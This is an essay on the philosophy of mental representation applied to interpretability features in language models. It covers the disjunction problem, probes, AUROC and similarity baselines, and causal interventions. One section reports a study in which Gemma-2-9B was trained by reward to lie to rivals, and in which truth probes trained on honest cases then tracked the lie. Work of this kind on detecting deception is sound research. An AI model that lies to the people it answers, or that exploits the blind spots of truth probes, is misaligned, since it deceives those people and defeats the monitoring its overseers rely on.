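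Crane's argument seems stronger for people than for language models. To say that a feature makes replies *comforting*, researchers have to group differently worded replies by meaning. But readers can give the replies a meaning even if nothing inside the model has one. If a jukebox button plays only sad songs, a description of what the button does must mention sadness, but this doesn't make the wiring behind it about sadness. So having to mention meaning when describing a model's output doesn't show that the state causing that output has meaning.

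### Crane's railway

Crane's main objection is that Stich can't say what makes a state syntactic. A symbol in the brain has many properties unrelated to meaning, such as its chemical composition, and most of them are not syntactic. Fodor can say that the syntactic properties are the ones that let the symbol play its part in inference and in causing intentional behaviour. If Stich gives the same answer, he relies on behaviour that psychologists classify by content. If he instead ignores beliefs and desires and looks for whatever rules best connect inputs, internal states and outputs, Crane thinks the word "syntactic" loses its meaning.

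To show this, Crane imagines someone who studies the trains of south-east England and claims that they form a syntactic system. Engines and carriages combine into "well-formed trains", the timetable supplies the rules, and passengers entering and leaving the stations are the inputs and outputs. The 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is whatever train leaves and arrives at the right times, regardless of its appearance. All of this is true, but the railway has only a causal structure, as do the solar system and the economy, and nothing about it is syntactic. He concludes that only semantics can separate syntax from other kinds of causal structure.

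This is a good reason to be careful with the word "syntax", but it is a weaker objection to the idea that states without meaning could explain behaviour. A timetable predicts where trains will be without anyone having to suppose that the trains mean anything. Crane anticipates that Stich might give up the word, and replies that Stich would then have to find a structure in the mind that is neither semantic nor merely physiological. Researchers can already describe such a structure in a language model, since directions and their effects on one another are more abstract than the hardware that computes them. A shared state for fear might then be a state that many different inputs produce, and that has the same later effects whichever input produced it.

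### Form, role and fat syntax

Devitt thinks the debate has confused two kinds of property by calling both "syntactic". A symbol's *formal* properties are its own physical properties, such as the shape of some ink or a pattern of switches. Its *syntactic* properties are its role in relation to other symbols, such as being a noun. A sentence has the same syntactic properties whether it is written or spoken, even though ink and sound have very different formal properties. For a feature, the numbers in its direction φ are a formal property, while its effects on other features are part of its syntactic role.

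Devitt also distinguishes three kinds of mental process: from sensory input to thought, from one thought to another, and from thought to behaviour. Comparing the mind to a computer supports a syntactic account of the steps between thoughts, which Devitt accepts, but not of input or output. A word in someone's head means "echidna" instead of "platypus" largely because echidnas tend to set it off and platypuses don't. This is a relation to something outside the system of symbols, so it isn't syntactic in Devitt's sense. He calls it part of the word's *narrow meaning*, which depends on causal links to inputs, outputs and other states but doesn't settle what would make a thought true.

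Invariance tests examine these links between input and internal state. If "syntactic" covers only relations among internal states, a syntactic theory can't include the fact that the fear feature is active on a message about a break-in. In the essay on narrow content, Stich distinguishes *skinny* syntax, which sorts states only by their causal links with one another, from *fat* syntax, which also counts their links with stimuli and behaviour. He says he always meant the fat kind, which avoids the problem. But fat syntax and Devitt's narrow meaning then include much the same facts, and much of the disagreement is about what to call them. Stich admits he doesn't know how anyone could settle whether narrow content deserves to be called content.

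Fat syntax still sorts mental states more finely than content does. If a reliable informant tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, that there is a fat cat in the room, both come to believe it, so their states have the same content. But many sights and sounds would give this belief to Stich and not to Keller, so the states differ in fat syntax. Differences in how well people reason have a similar effect, since the same belief will lead them to different conclusions. Stich therefore argues that laws stated in terms of content are too coarse to describe how minds work, even if they use Fodor's narrow content, which is supposed to be the same for physical copies like Stich and his double.

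The point applies to features, though it doesn't clearly favour Stich, because the best way to classify features depends on the question. Imagine one model that accepts only text and another that also accepts photographs. Each has a feature that is active whenever its input shows someone afraid. The features have different fat syntax because photographs can activate only one of them, and an engineer who wants to predict what each model will do needs to know this. But someone who wants to know whether both models detect fear will find it more useful to classify the features by content.

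### Do syntactic states have the same problem?

Aydede replies to Stich that sorting states by their causal role leads to the same troubles that Stich blames on content. The law about P and Q applies to every pair of formulas, so it can't distinguish the state that goes with "McKinley was assassinated" from any other state with a formula of the same logical form. To tell such states apart, the theory also needs laws about particular formulas, which would be the syntactic counterparts of statements like "anyone who comes to believe that something is a cow will typically come to believe that it is an animal".

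Once the theory contains such laws, Mrs T is a problem for Stich as well. She no longer moves from "McKinley was assassinated" to "McKinley is dead", so her state has lost some of the causal links that distinguish it from other states. If it is no longer the same syntactic state, the theory fails to capture the pattern in her behaviour, just as a content-based theory does. If it is still the same state, somebody has to decide how many links a state can lose. Stich requires a state to obey only "a substantial number" of the laws, which Aydede observes is vague too.

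The argument is convincing but limited. If both ways of sorting states are vague, vagueness is no reason to prefer either. Aydede sets aside whether content has the faults that Stich finds in it.

Within a single neural network, researchers can avoid some of this vagueness because they can identify a feature by the numbers in its direction φ and find the same direction again for every input, which nobody can do for Mrs T's belief. The difficulty returns when researchers compare two networks, or one network before and after further training, because the numbers may differ even if the features have similar causes and effects. Whether the networks have "the same" fear feature depends on how similar researchers require those causes and effects to be, and they have to choose this whether or not they think the feature has meaning.

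### Relays and glosses

Ramsey agrees with Stich that nobody should treat an internal state as a representation without a good reason. He asks for a job description, an account of how the state serves as a representation in the system. Someone could know that a quarter is worth 25 cents and what it does inside a vending machine without knowing that people exchange it for goods. Similarly, a theory might specify what a state corresponds to and what it causes without explaining how the system uses it to stand for something. Ramsey thinks the symbols in traditional computer models of the mind can meet this requirement.

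In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey is sceptical about representation in neural networks. He argues that many of the internal states that researchers call representations only respond reliably to some condition and pass on its effects. A gun's firing pin does this too, since it moves when someone pulls the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger. On this view, a feature that is active whenever a text involves fear, and that makes a comforting reply more likely, might not represent fear either.

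This challenge also applies to Yetman's four conditions for representation. The firing pin carries information about the trigger, the gun can exploit this information, and the pin is one of the causes of the shot. The gun also behaves fairly robustly, since it fires whoever pulls the trigger and however they hold it. If this is enough for representation, representations are common and we learn little about a feature by calling it one. If it isn't enough, we still need the job description Ramsey demands. Complexity alone can't answer the challenge, because even if a network uses its features in more complicated ways than a gun uses its pin, a longer chain of causes is still a chain of causes.

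Egan later developed a position between those of Stich and his critics, which she defends in *Deflating Mental Representation*. She holds that a computational theory describes which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how it does so. The everyday content that researchers assign to the mechanism's states is a *gloss* that connects the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. For the fear feature, the theory would consist of the weights, the sum φ · h and what later layers do with the result. "Fear" would be the gloss that helps people see why this arithmetic is useful for replying to frightened users.

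This lets researchers keep their labels without claiming that meaning is something extra in the network. But it also makes the choice of label depend partly on what they want to explain. A hospital might call the feature "patient distress" and a film studio might call it "suspense". If each label fits how the feature behaves on that institution's texts, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

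### What a perfect score would show

If the fear feature passed every test of invariance, it would be active on frightened messages in every language and wording, and inactive on "I'm afraid we're closed". Suppressing it would stop the model from comforting frightened users, whatever words they used.

Such results would be strong evidence against separate surface detectors. Suppose that ten of the tests describe fear without any of the usual words. If the feature follows some surface cue, the cue might still turn up by accident in 30 per cent of such texts. If the feature belongs to a shared state for fear, it might respond to 90 per cent of them. The chance of passing all ten tests is then

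- 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006 for a surface cue, and
- 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for a shared state.

The results favour the shared state by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If all ten texts come from thrillers, one cue might appear in all of them or in none, and the ten tests would then favour the shared state by little more than the factor of 3 that a single test gives.

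But the calculation is the same for a shared state that means fear and for one that only has the right causes and effects. Both should respond to 90 per cent of the texts, so the factor between them is 1, however many tests are run. Suppressing the feature doesn't separate them either, because we would expect the same effects in either case. Stich could accept every result as a fact about fat syntax, Ramsey could describe the feature as a relay with many inputs, and Egan could call "fear" a useful gloss.

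The need to explain success and error in the world might still favour meaning. Suppose the feature is slightly imperfect, and a user pastes in a shop's message, "I'm afraid we're closed on Mondays". The feature activates and the model offers comfort the user doesn't need. A syntactic account can trace every step from the word "afraid" to the reply, but it doesn't identify any step as a mistake. If the feature is supposed to indicate fear, activating here is a mistake of the same kind as failing to activate for a frightened user who writes calmly.

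A defender of the syntactic account might answer that the feature's activity usually correlates with fear in users, and that the model's replies help when this correlation holds and miss the point when it fails. This explains success and error without mentioning content. But it goes beyond Stich's theory, whose laws cover only stimuli, internal states and behaviour, not whether a user is afraid. So explaining why the replies succeed does seem to require some relation between the feature and fear. Whether this relation amounts to content depends on what else content requires.

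Predicting new triggers might also favour explanations that use meaning. As in the pedestrian's case, the label "fear" covers triggers that nobody has listed, such as a Welsh message about a spider in the bath. Stich would say that the label is only a guide for finding the causal role, and that researchers can discard the label once they know the role in full. In a sense, they could already know the full role of a feature in a neural network, because they can run the network on the Welsh message and see what the feature does. This always gives the right answer for the input they run, but it doesn't show what to expect from the next one.

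A short description that predicts new triggers just as well without mentioning fear would support the syntactic reading more strongly. A language model learns to predict text, so one candidate is that the feature is active wherever human writers would probably continue with words of comfort or alarm. This description would also cover the Welsh message. Its predictions differ from those of the fear description for scenes where someone is afraid but writers usually continue with a joke, as in slapstick comedy, and for scenes where people offer comfort although nobody is afraid, as at many funerals.

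## What decides whether a feature means the concept, the cue or either one?

Anyone who thinks features have content needs a rule that determines what a feature is about and allows the feature to be wrong. The simplest rule is that a feature is about whatever correlates with it.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that this rule fails. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The cow has set off the state that horses usually set off. If the state is about whatever sets it off, then it is about "horse or cow at night", and the person has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem that "I'm afraid we're closed" raised for the fear feature, and any further error can be added to the description in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related difficulty. When a person sees a dog, the resulting brain state correlates with the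 dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and correlation doesn't show which of these the state is about.

### A horse feature and a dark picture of a cow

Wentworth and Petersen's published dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025) applies the cow example to an imagined neural network that generates images by cleaning up noisy pictures. The network has a direction in its activations for horses. When someone gives it a picture of a cow at night, the horse direction becomes active and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse.

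A feature that is active for horses and some dark cows may be a horse feature that sometimes activates by mistake, or an accurate detector of something broader that includes dark cows. Which interpretation researchers adopt affects how they search for features. If they look for a direction that is active when and only when a horse is present, they will reject a horse feature that is sometimes wrong. They may also call it polysemantic, although it has only one meaning and the network has misclassified some pictures.

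A commenter on the dialogue points out that the measurement may be at fault. Training can distort a sparse autoencoder's features, so its horse feature might be active on dark cows even if the network's own horse detector is not. Researchers need to rule this out before they decide whether the network is wrong.

### Correlation favours the wider label

Suppose a researcher shows the network 480 pictures of horses, 20 of cows at night and 500 of other things. The feature is active on all the horses and all the cows at night, and on nothing else. It then carries 1 bit of information about "horse or cow at night" but only about 0.88 bits about "horse". A researcher who always picks the label that the feature carries the most information about will choose the wider one. They will widen it again whenever a new kind of picture activates the feature, so this method never counts an activation as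 a mistake.

The researcher could prefer "horse" because it is simpler and nearly as informative, but then the number of errors depends on how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a short label. Another commenter suggests the label "looks like a horse", which is true of the dark cow. This describes the feature sensibly, but it only moves the mistake to a later step, where the network treats something that looks like a horse as a horse.

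Agreement between networks doesn't help much in deciding whether a feature means the concept or the cue. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models come to organise their inputs alike because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. Two networks that both group dark cows with horses would agree perfectly, and nobody could tell from their agreement whether both were wrong. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who found that chance resemblances become more common as models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

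### What training optimised the feature for

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers responded to the disjunction problem with teleosemantics, which ties a state's content to its function, or purpose. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because pumping helped our ancestors survive, while the noise made no difference, so the heart's function is to pump. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a state may have the function of indicating horses even when a cow triggers it.

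For a neural network, training can take the place of natural selection. Wentworth concludes that researchers would need to examine both what a direction does and what training optimised it for, although he doesn't commit to this account of function. Suppose an image classifier's training set included dark cows labelled "cow". Whenever the horse feature pushed the network towards answering "horse" on one of these pictures, training changed the weights to reduce that push. If the feature is still somewhat active on dark cows, we have good reason to call this an error.

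But if the training set contained no cows at night, training never favoured "horse" over "horse or cow at night". A commenter makes the same objection about people, whose ancestors may never have seen a cow at night, and suggests looking at future selection instead. If a friend says "that was a cow, you can tell from the horns" and the person's "horse" state then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response was a malfunction. This gives an answer in more cases, but it has the odd result that whether a network's feature is wrong now would depend on whether someone later retrains the network.

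It is also unclear whether training gives functions to individual features at all, since it adjusts the whole network to reduce the error in its output. Another commenter notes that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each of its parts responded to a strange mixture, such as horses, dark cows and submarines, provided there were enough parts and later layers combined them correctly. Language models are trained to predict text. Petersen observes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words well, in which case it hasn't made an error by the standard of its training objective. Its features might have the function of tracking horses only where this helps to predict what people write about them.

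Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a well-known objection to teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy behaves like the original, but it has no history of selection, so on the classical theory its states are about nothing. A network whose weights matched those of a trained network by pure chance would raise the same problem. It would pass every test its twin passed, but its features would have no function. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman's states can acquire content once he starts to interact with his surroundings and learn from the results. That is plausible for a person, but a language model with fixed weights can learn only from the text in its prompt, and it isn't obvious that this would be enough.

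### False predictions

A reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue rejects the appeal to function and looks instead at what an observer predicts. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night will expect to see a horse when they shine a torch at it. If they see a cow, their prediction was false, whatever evolution selected their brain states for. If they had instead expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, their brain state might have meant "horse or cow at night".

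In the image generator, a researcher would examine what the later layers do when the horse feature is active. If the network gives every dark cow a mane, the later layers are treating the animal as a horse, and comparing the output with the original photograph will reveal the error. If the network adds horns about as often as a mane, the wider label fits better. The network might also produce a normal cow because other features correct the error before it reaches the output. In that case, the horse feature's activity doesn't mean that the network as a whole has misidentified the animal.

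A neural network's designers decide what its output numbers stand for, such as the brightness of a pixel or the probability of a word, so anyone can compare its predictions with the real picture or text. This weakens the objection that a prediction can be false only if it is already about something, and that the question of content has therefore just moved to the prediction. It is harder to find which internal state is responsible when an output is wrong.

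### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out experiments to test whether the activations in a chosen layer of a network represent a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network must perform a task on which its outputs can be scored. Harding proposes three criteria for representation: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses this information to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

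| Criterion | What the researcher does | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe to read the property off the activations | The probe does well on new inputs |
| Use | Changes the activations so that probes for the property become less certain | The network's output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | Changes the activations so that probes for the property move towards the true answer | The network's output gets better |

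Harding illustrates the last experiment with an imaginary mistake by the language model BERT. BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

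For the experiment on use, suppose a probe is 95 per cent sure that "waltzes" is a noun. Its uncertainty is then about 0.29 bits. If the researcher's change lowers the probe's confidence to 60 per cent, its uncertainty rises to about 0.97 bits, so the activations now give it less information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, and they may not read them as this probe does, so Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. In practice, researchers would train several such probes and treat them as a sample.

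As a control, she also requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same answers after either intervention as before. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb has to agree with "man", not "children". A researcher might remove information about which nouns are singular and find that BERT no longer prefers "waves" to "wave". But if the same change also scrambled BERT's information about the sentence's structure, the result wouldn't show that BERT had been using the information about number.

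Harding uses this condition to criticise a popular erasure method called iterative null space projection. The method trains a linear probe for a property, removes from the activations all the information the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes until none succeeds. Her first objection is that the method removes only what linear probes can detect. A non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards, and later layers might too, so the network may still be using the information even if its output doesn't change. Her second objection is that the method removes more than it needs to, because it makes the probes as uncertain as possible when a smaller change would do. This can erase information about other properties, and such overlap is unavoidable if there are more properties than dimensions. Erasing fear might therefore also erase part of danger or sadness, which would make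 it hard to attribute a change in the output to fear alone. Harding still thinks the method can give rough evidence that a network uses a property.

Harding's experiments help with the dark cow, but they don't fully solve the disjunction problem. Suppose a researcher changes the activations so that the probes no longer detect a horse, and the network then produces a better picture of the cow. By her test, the original activations misrepresented whether the picture showed a horse. But if the researcher starts with the property "horse or cow at night", the probes already give the true answer. There is nothing to correct, so the same activations count as accurate.

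The control condition can sometimes decide between the two descriptions. The researcher has to change what the activations indicate about "horse" without changing what they indicate about "horse or cow at night". This is possible if the network also has information that separates horses from dark cows. If both properties depend on the same direction, any change to one will change the other. Harding accepts that when properties are correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. That seems right for a network whose training never required it to distinguish dark cows from horses.

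Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's three criteria for deciding when activations count as representations.

### Standards for representations of truth

Harding's criteria apply to any property of an input. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a language model to have something like beliefs, which they look for in an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

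- Accuracy: what researchers read off the state is mostly correct on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state is logically consistent, works for compound sentences and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the state is the same across different subjects, and researchers can read it in the same way for all of them.
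- Use: the model tends to use the state, as it would use a belief, to determine what it writes.

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on questions with settled answers, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe for one of these properties could score as well as a probe for truth, so accuracy alone can't show which one a probe tracks. Coherence doesn't exclude these other properties either, since what most Westerners believe may also be fairly consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein had already found that some accurate probes failed on sentences containing "not".

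Uniformity helps exclude cues that work for only one subject. A probe that works on statements about cities should also work, with the same weights, on statements about numbers or job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein count it as a failure of uniformity if the model stores truth along one direction for every subject but reverses the sign for some, because researchers would have to read the direction differently depending on the subject. If a state were highly uniform, researchers could learn to read it on questions with known answers and then read it on questions where nobody knows the answer.

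A feature can be uniform across subjects and still track a cue that accompanies the concept in all of them. For example, a feature that tracks what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could respond the same way to statements about cities, numbers and medicine. To detect this, researchers need false statements that most Westerners believe, or true ones that most don't.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that ensures a representation is useful to researchers. What counts as uniform also depends on the researchers' tools. Herrmann and Levinstein mention evidence that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers. If researchers could predict the right layer for each sentence, their method might work across many subjects even if the state wasn't always in the same layer. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that a model could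 track truth piecemeal. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal state for truth. Low uniformity is therefore evidence against a shared state, but it leaves open whether the separate states have content.

They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents truth can always mark a false sentence as true. This is correct once researchers know that an internal state represents truth. Until then, researchers still face the disjunction problem, because a state that is active on a popular falsehood may be either a truth feature making an error or a feature that accurately tracks popular belief.

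### Do these theories assume what they need to explain?

All of these proposals assume a system whose states can already be about something. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that five major approaches to the mind, including teleosemantics, cannot explain how any system first reaches that point. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose meaning. But teleosemantics assigns content to a state only if selection favoured it for guiding behaviour in the right way, and Wu thinks a system that uses its states this way is already organised to represent. The usual theories explain that organisation by referring to some earlier representation, which raises the same question again.

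A defender of teleosemantics could describe the early stages in purely causal terms. A state occurs when a predator is near, the animal runs, and animals with this mechanism leave more offspring. Wu would answer that this describes some physical states without explaining why they count as representations. That answer has some force, since Ramsey's firing pin also has a function but doesn't represent anything. But it seems to show that the theory lacks a good account of what representation requires, not that it is circular.

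The argument affects what researchers can conclude from the tests. They can say that *if* the feature represents anything, it represents horses rather than "horse or cow at night", but the tests don't establish that it represents anything. The methods and results stay the same, because researchers can train a probe, change some activations and measure the output without assuming that anything in the network has meaning. Wu also treats what a state represents and how it can be wrong as separate questions from how representation begins.

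Wu's standard for error is stricter than Harding's. Wu requires the system's own organisation to register a failure, so an outside observer's judgment is not enough. In Harding's experiments, the researcher chooses the task, and the task determines what counts as a good output. A network whose later layers detected and corrected the horse feature's response to dark cows might come closer to Wu's standard than one that just produced a bad picture.

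Wu expects a system with real representations to keep tracking content when statistical patterns no longer match it, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models often failed in such cases. Wu doesn't claim that these results show a lack of representation, and more recent models may do better. The studies also tested the models' answers, so the results don't rule out that an internal state tracked the content and a later step didn't use it.

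## How can a test separate a concept from its usual cues?

A cue is a surface pattern that usually accompanies a concept, as the word "afraid" accompanies fear. Researchers can find out which of the two a feature responds to, even if philosophers disagree about whether it means either one.

### Crossing the concept with the cue

The simplest complete design uses four kinds of input. Researchers write many sentences of each kind and record a feature's average activation on each kind. The activations below are invented.

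| Kind of input | Example | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concept and cue | "She was terrified." | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Concept only | "The footsteps stopped outside her door." | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cue only | "I'm afraid we're closed." | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Neither | "The shop opens at nine." | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Anyone who compared only "both" with "neither" would find a difference of 0.8 for each feature and might label both of them "fear". The full design separates them. The effect of the concept is the average change in activation when fear is added and the cue stays as it was, and the effect of the cue is the reverse:

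concept effect = ½[(both − cue only) + (concept only − neither)]

cue effect = ½[(both − concept only) + (cue only − neither)]

For feature A, the concept effect is ½[(0.9 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.1)] = 0.7 and the cue effect is ½[(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.2 − 0.1)] = 0.1. For feature B, the concept effect is 0.1 and the cue effect is 0.7.

These averages can hide differences between features. A feature C that needs both fear and a fear word might have activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order of the table. A feature D for which either is enough might have 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Both features have concept and cue effects of 0.4, but C would miss frightened people who avoid the usual words, while D would activate strongly on a fear word used without fear, as in the closed shop example. Reporting all four activations is therefore safer than reporting only the two effects.

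The design also works only if the four kinds of sentence are otherwise alike, without differences such as the thriller phrasing of the footsteps. Researchers can come closer to this with minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect, like the Tylenol messages in which only the dose changes. They can also cross the concept with several cues at once, but each added cue doubles the number of kinds of input, so one concept and five cues require 64.

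### When the concept and the cue always coincide

Many collections of text contain only the first and last rows of the table. Suppose a feature's activation follows the formula

activation = k + c × concept + s × cue

where "concept" and "cue" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the two always have the same value, the data determine only the sum c + s, which is 0.8 for both A and B. Splitting this into 0.7 and 0.1 fits exactly as well as splitting it into 0.1 and 0.7. More sentences of the same two kinds would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but would never show how to divide it.

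The same limit applies to methods that discover features without labels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. Even a method mathematically guaranteed to recover whatever varies in the data would not separate the two.

In principle, a few examples where a concept and its usual cue don't occur together are enough to show which one a feature tracks. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by generating sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varying how strongly positive sentiment correlated with science as the subject. Probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and did worse beyond that. So a dataset doesn't have to be perfectly balanced, but a handful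 of exceptions may not be enough for current methods.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

A common score for a probe or feature is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three fearful texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three neutral ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the fearful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

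An AUROC of 1 means every positive example ranks above every negative one, and guessing would give 0.5. Below 0.5, negative examples tend to rank above positive ones. An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, since reversing the ranking would make it perfect.

A feature's score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If we treat each activation in the table as coming from a single text, feature B gets an AUROC of 1 for fear on "both" against "neither" and 0 on "concept only" against "cue only". On all four kinds together it gets 0.75, so B could look like a mediocre fear detector even though it mostly responds to the words.

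Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows what this can do to a probe for truth. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then somebody asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. When the ally asks, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal:

- with an ally, answer = truth
- with a rival, answer = 1 − truth

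A probe trained only on allies gets exactly the same labels whether the researcher calls them "truth" or "prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the positive examples for one label are the negative examples for the other, so every pair that the probe ranks correctly for truth is a pair that it ranks wrongly for the prescribed answer. The two scores must satisfy

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

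Jayabahu rewarded a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies scored an average of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. Its outputs matched the prescribed answer instead, for which it scored 0.994. The truth could still be read from the same activations, since a new probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 for truth.

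This is good evidence that the low score didn't come from a loss of information. But separating the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. And since the prompt states the secret bit outright, the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt.

Aliasing also doesn't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rivals. In another experiment, two probes under the same prompt were both perfect on allies, so ally accuracy could not distinguish them, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals.

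### How similar are two internal states?

To find out whether a state survives a change of surface, researchers often compare the activity that two inputs produce. With a sparse autoencoder, they can list the features that are active on each input and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two lists:

J = features on both lists / features on at least one list

If two texts activate 100 features each and share 73, they activate 127 different features altogether, so their Jaccard similarity J is 73/127, or about 0.57. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so we can compare two spellings of the same sentence this way.

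Jaccard similarity treats a barely active feature like a very active one. Cosine similarity takes strength into account. For two lists of activations u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers also use it to compare the directions of two features or probes.

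These numbers have to be compared with a random baseline, the value that unrelated items would give. If each list were a random draw of 100 features out of 16,000, the two lists would share less than one feature on average, and 0.57 would be far above chance. But some features are active on almost any text. If 60 such features appear on both lists, two texts about unrelated subjects will already have a Jaccard similarity of about 60/140, or 0.43.

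Cosine similarity has the same problem. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, but the activations of two real texts usually share a large component. Suppose this shared component has length 3 and each text adds its own component of length 1, perpendicular to everything else. The cosine is then 9/10, although the texts share nothing beyond what all texts share. The right baseline is the cosine between other pairs of real texts, ideally ones with the same length, language and format.

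Two directions can also have a high cosine and still behave very differently. In the final layer of four models that had learned the game through rewards, Jayabahu found a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 between the truth probe trained on allies and the one trained on both groups, far above the random level. Such probes can still rank the same answers in opposite orders.

The AUROC baseline of 0.5 applies only to a feature chosen in advance. With five fearful and five neutral texts and no ties, an unrelated feature has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every fearful text above every neutral one. Among 10,000 such features, about 40 would be expected to get a perfect score by luck, so a feature chosen by searching needs a second test on new texts. Joshi and colleagues add that automatic labels for features can score well even when the underlying structure is random.

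### The neuron that changed its meaning

A neuron can appear to track a different, clear concept in each dataset used to examine it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

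The same was true of other neurons. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, and both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of cases. When the ten sentences were picked at random, both saw a pattern in 14 per cent of cases. But for the top sentences of 33 random directions, both saw a pattern in 82 per cent of cases. A recognisable theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four datasets.

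Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different cluster in each dataset. To test whether these top sentences were close together, they measured clustering with a version of Jaccard similarity for histograms. Both averages were small, but the score was higher where annotators had seen a pattern (0.026) than where they hadn't (0.010).

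Within a single dataset, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a consistent trend, with the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs. This is a reason to test labels on several datasets, although doing so reduces the risk of the illusion without removing it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from at least two parts of a mixed collection of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

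### Moving a state from one input to another

Even a perfect score on the two-by-two design would show only that a feature correlates with fear. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers can run an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this as running a model on one input, the base, while setting part of its internal state to the value it would have on another input, the source.

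1. Choose a calm English message as the base and "Elle avait peur" as the source. Write down the prediction: if the feature carries fear, the reply to the calm message should become comforting.
2. Run the network on the source and record the feature's value, φ · h_source.
3. Run the network on the base. At the same layer, replace the feature's value with the recorded one and leave the rest of the activations alone. If φ has length 1, the new activations are h_base + (φ · h_source − φ · h_base)φ.
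4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the reply with the prediction.

The researcher then repeats this with sources from the other rows of the table. The value from the footsteps should also produce comfort, while the value from "I'm afraid we're closed" should change nothing.

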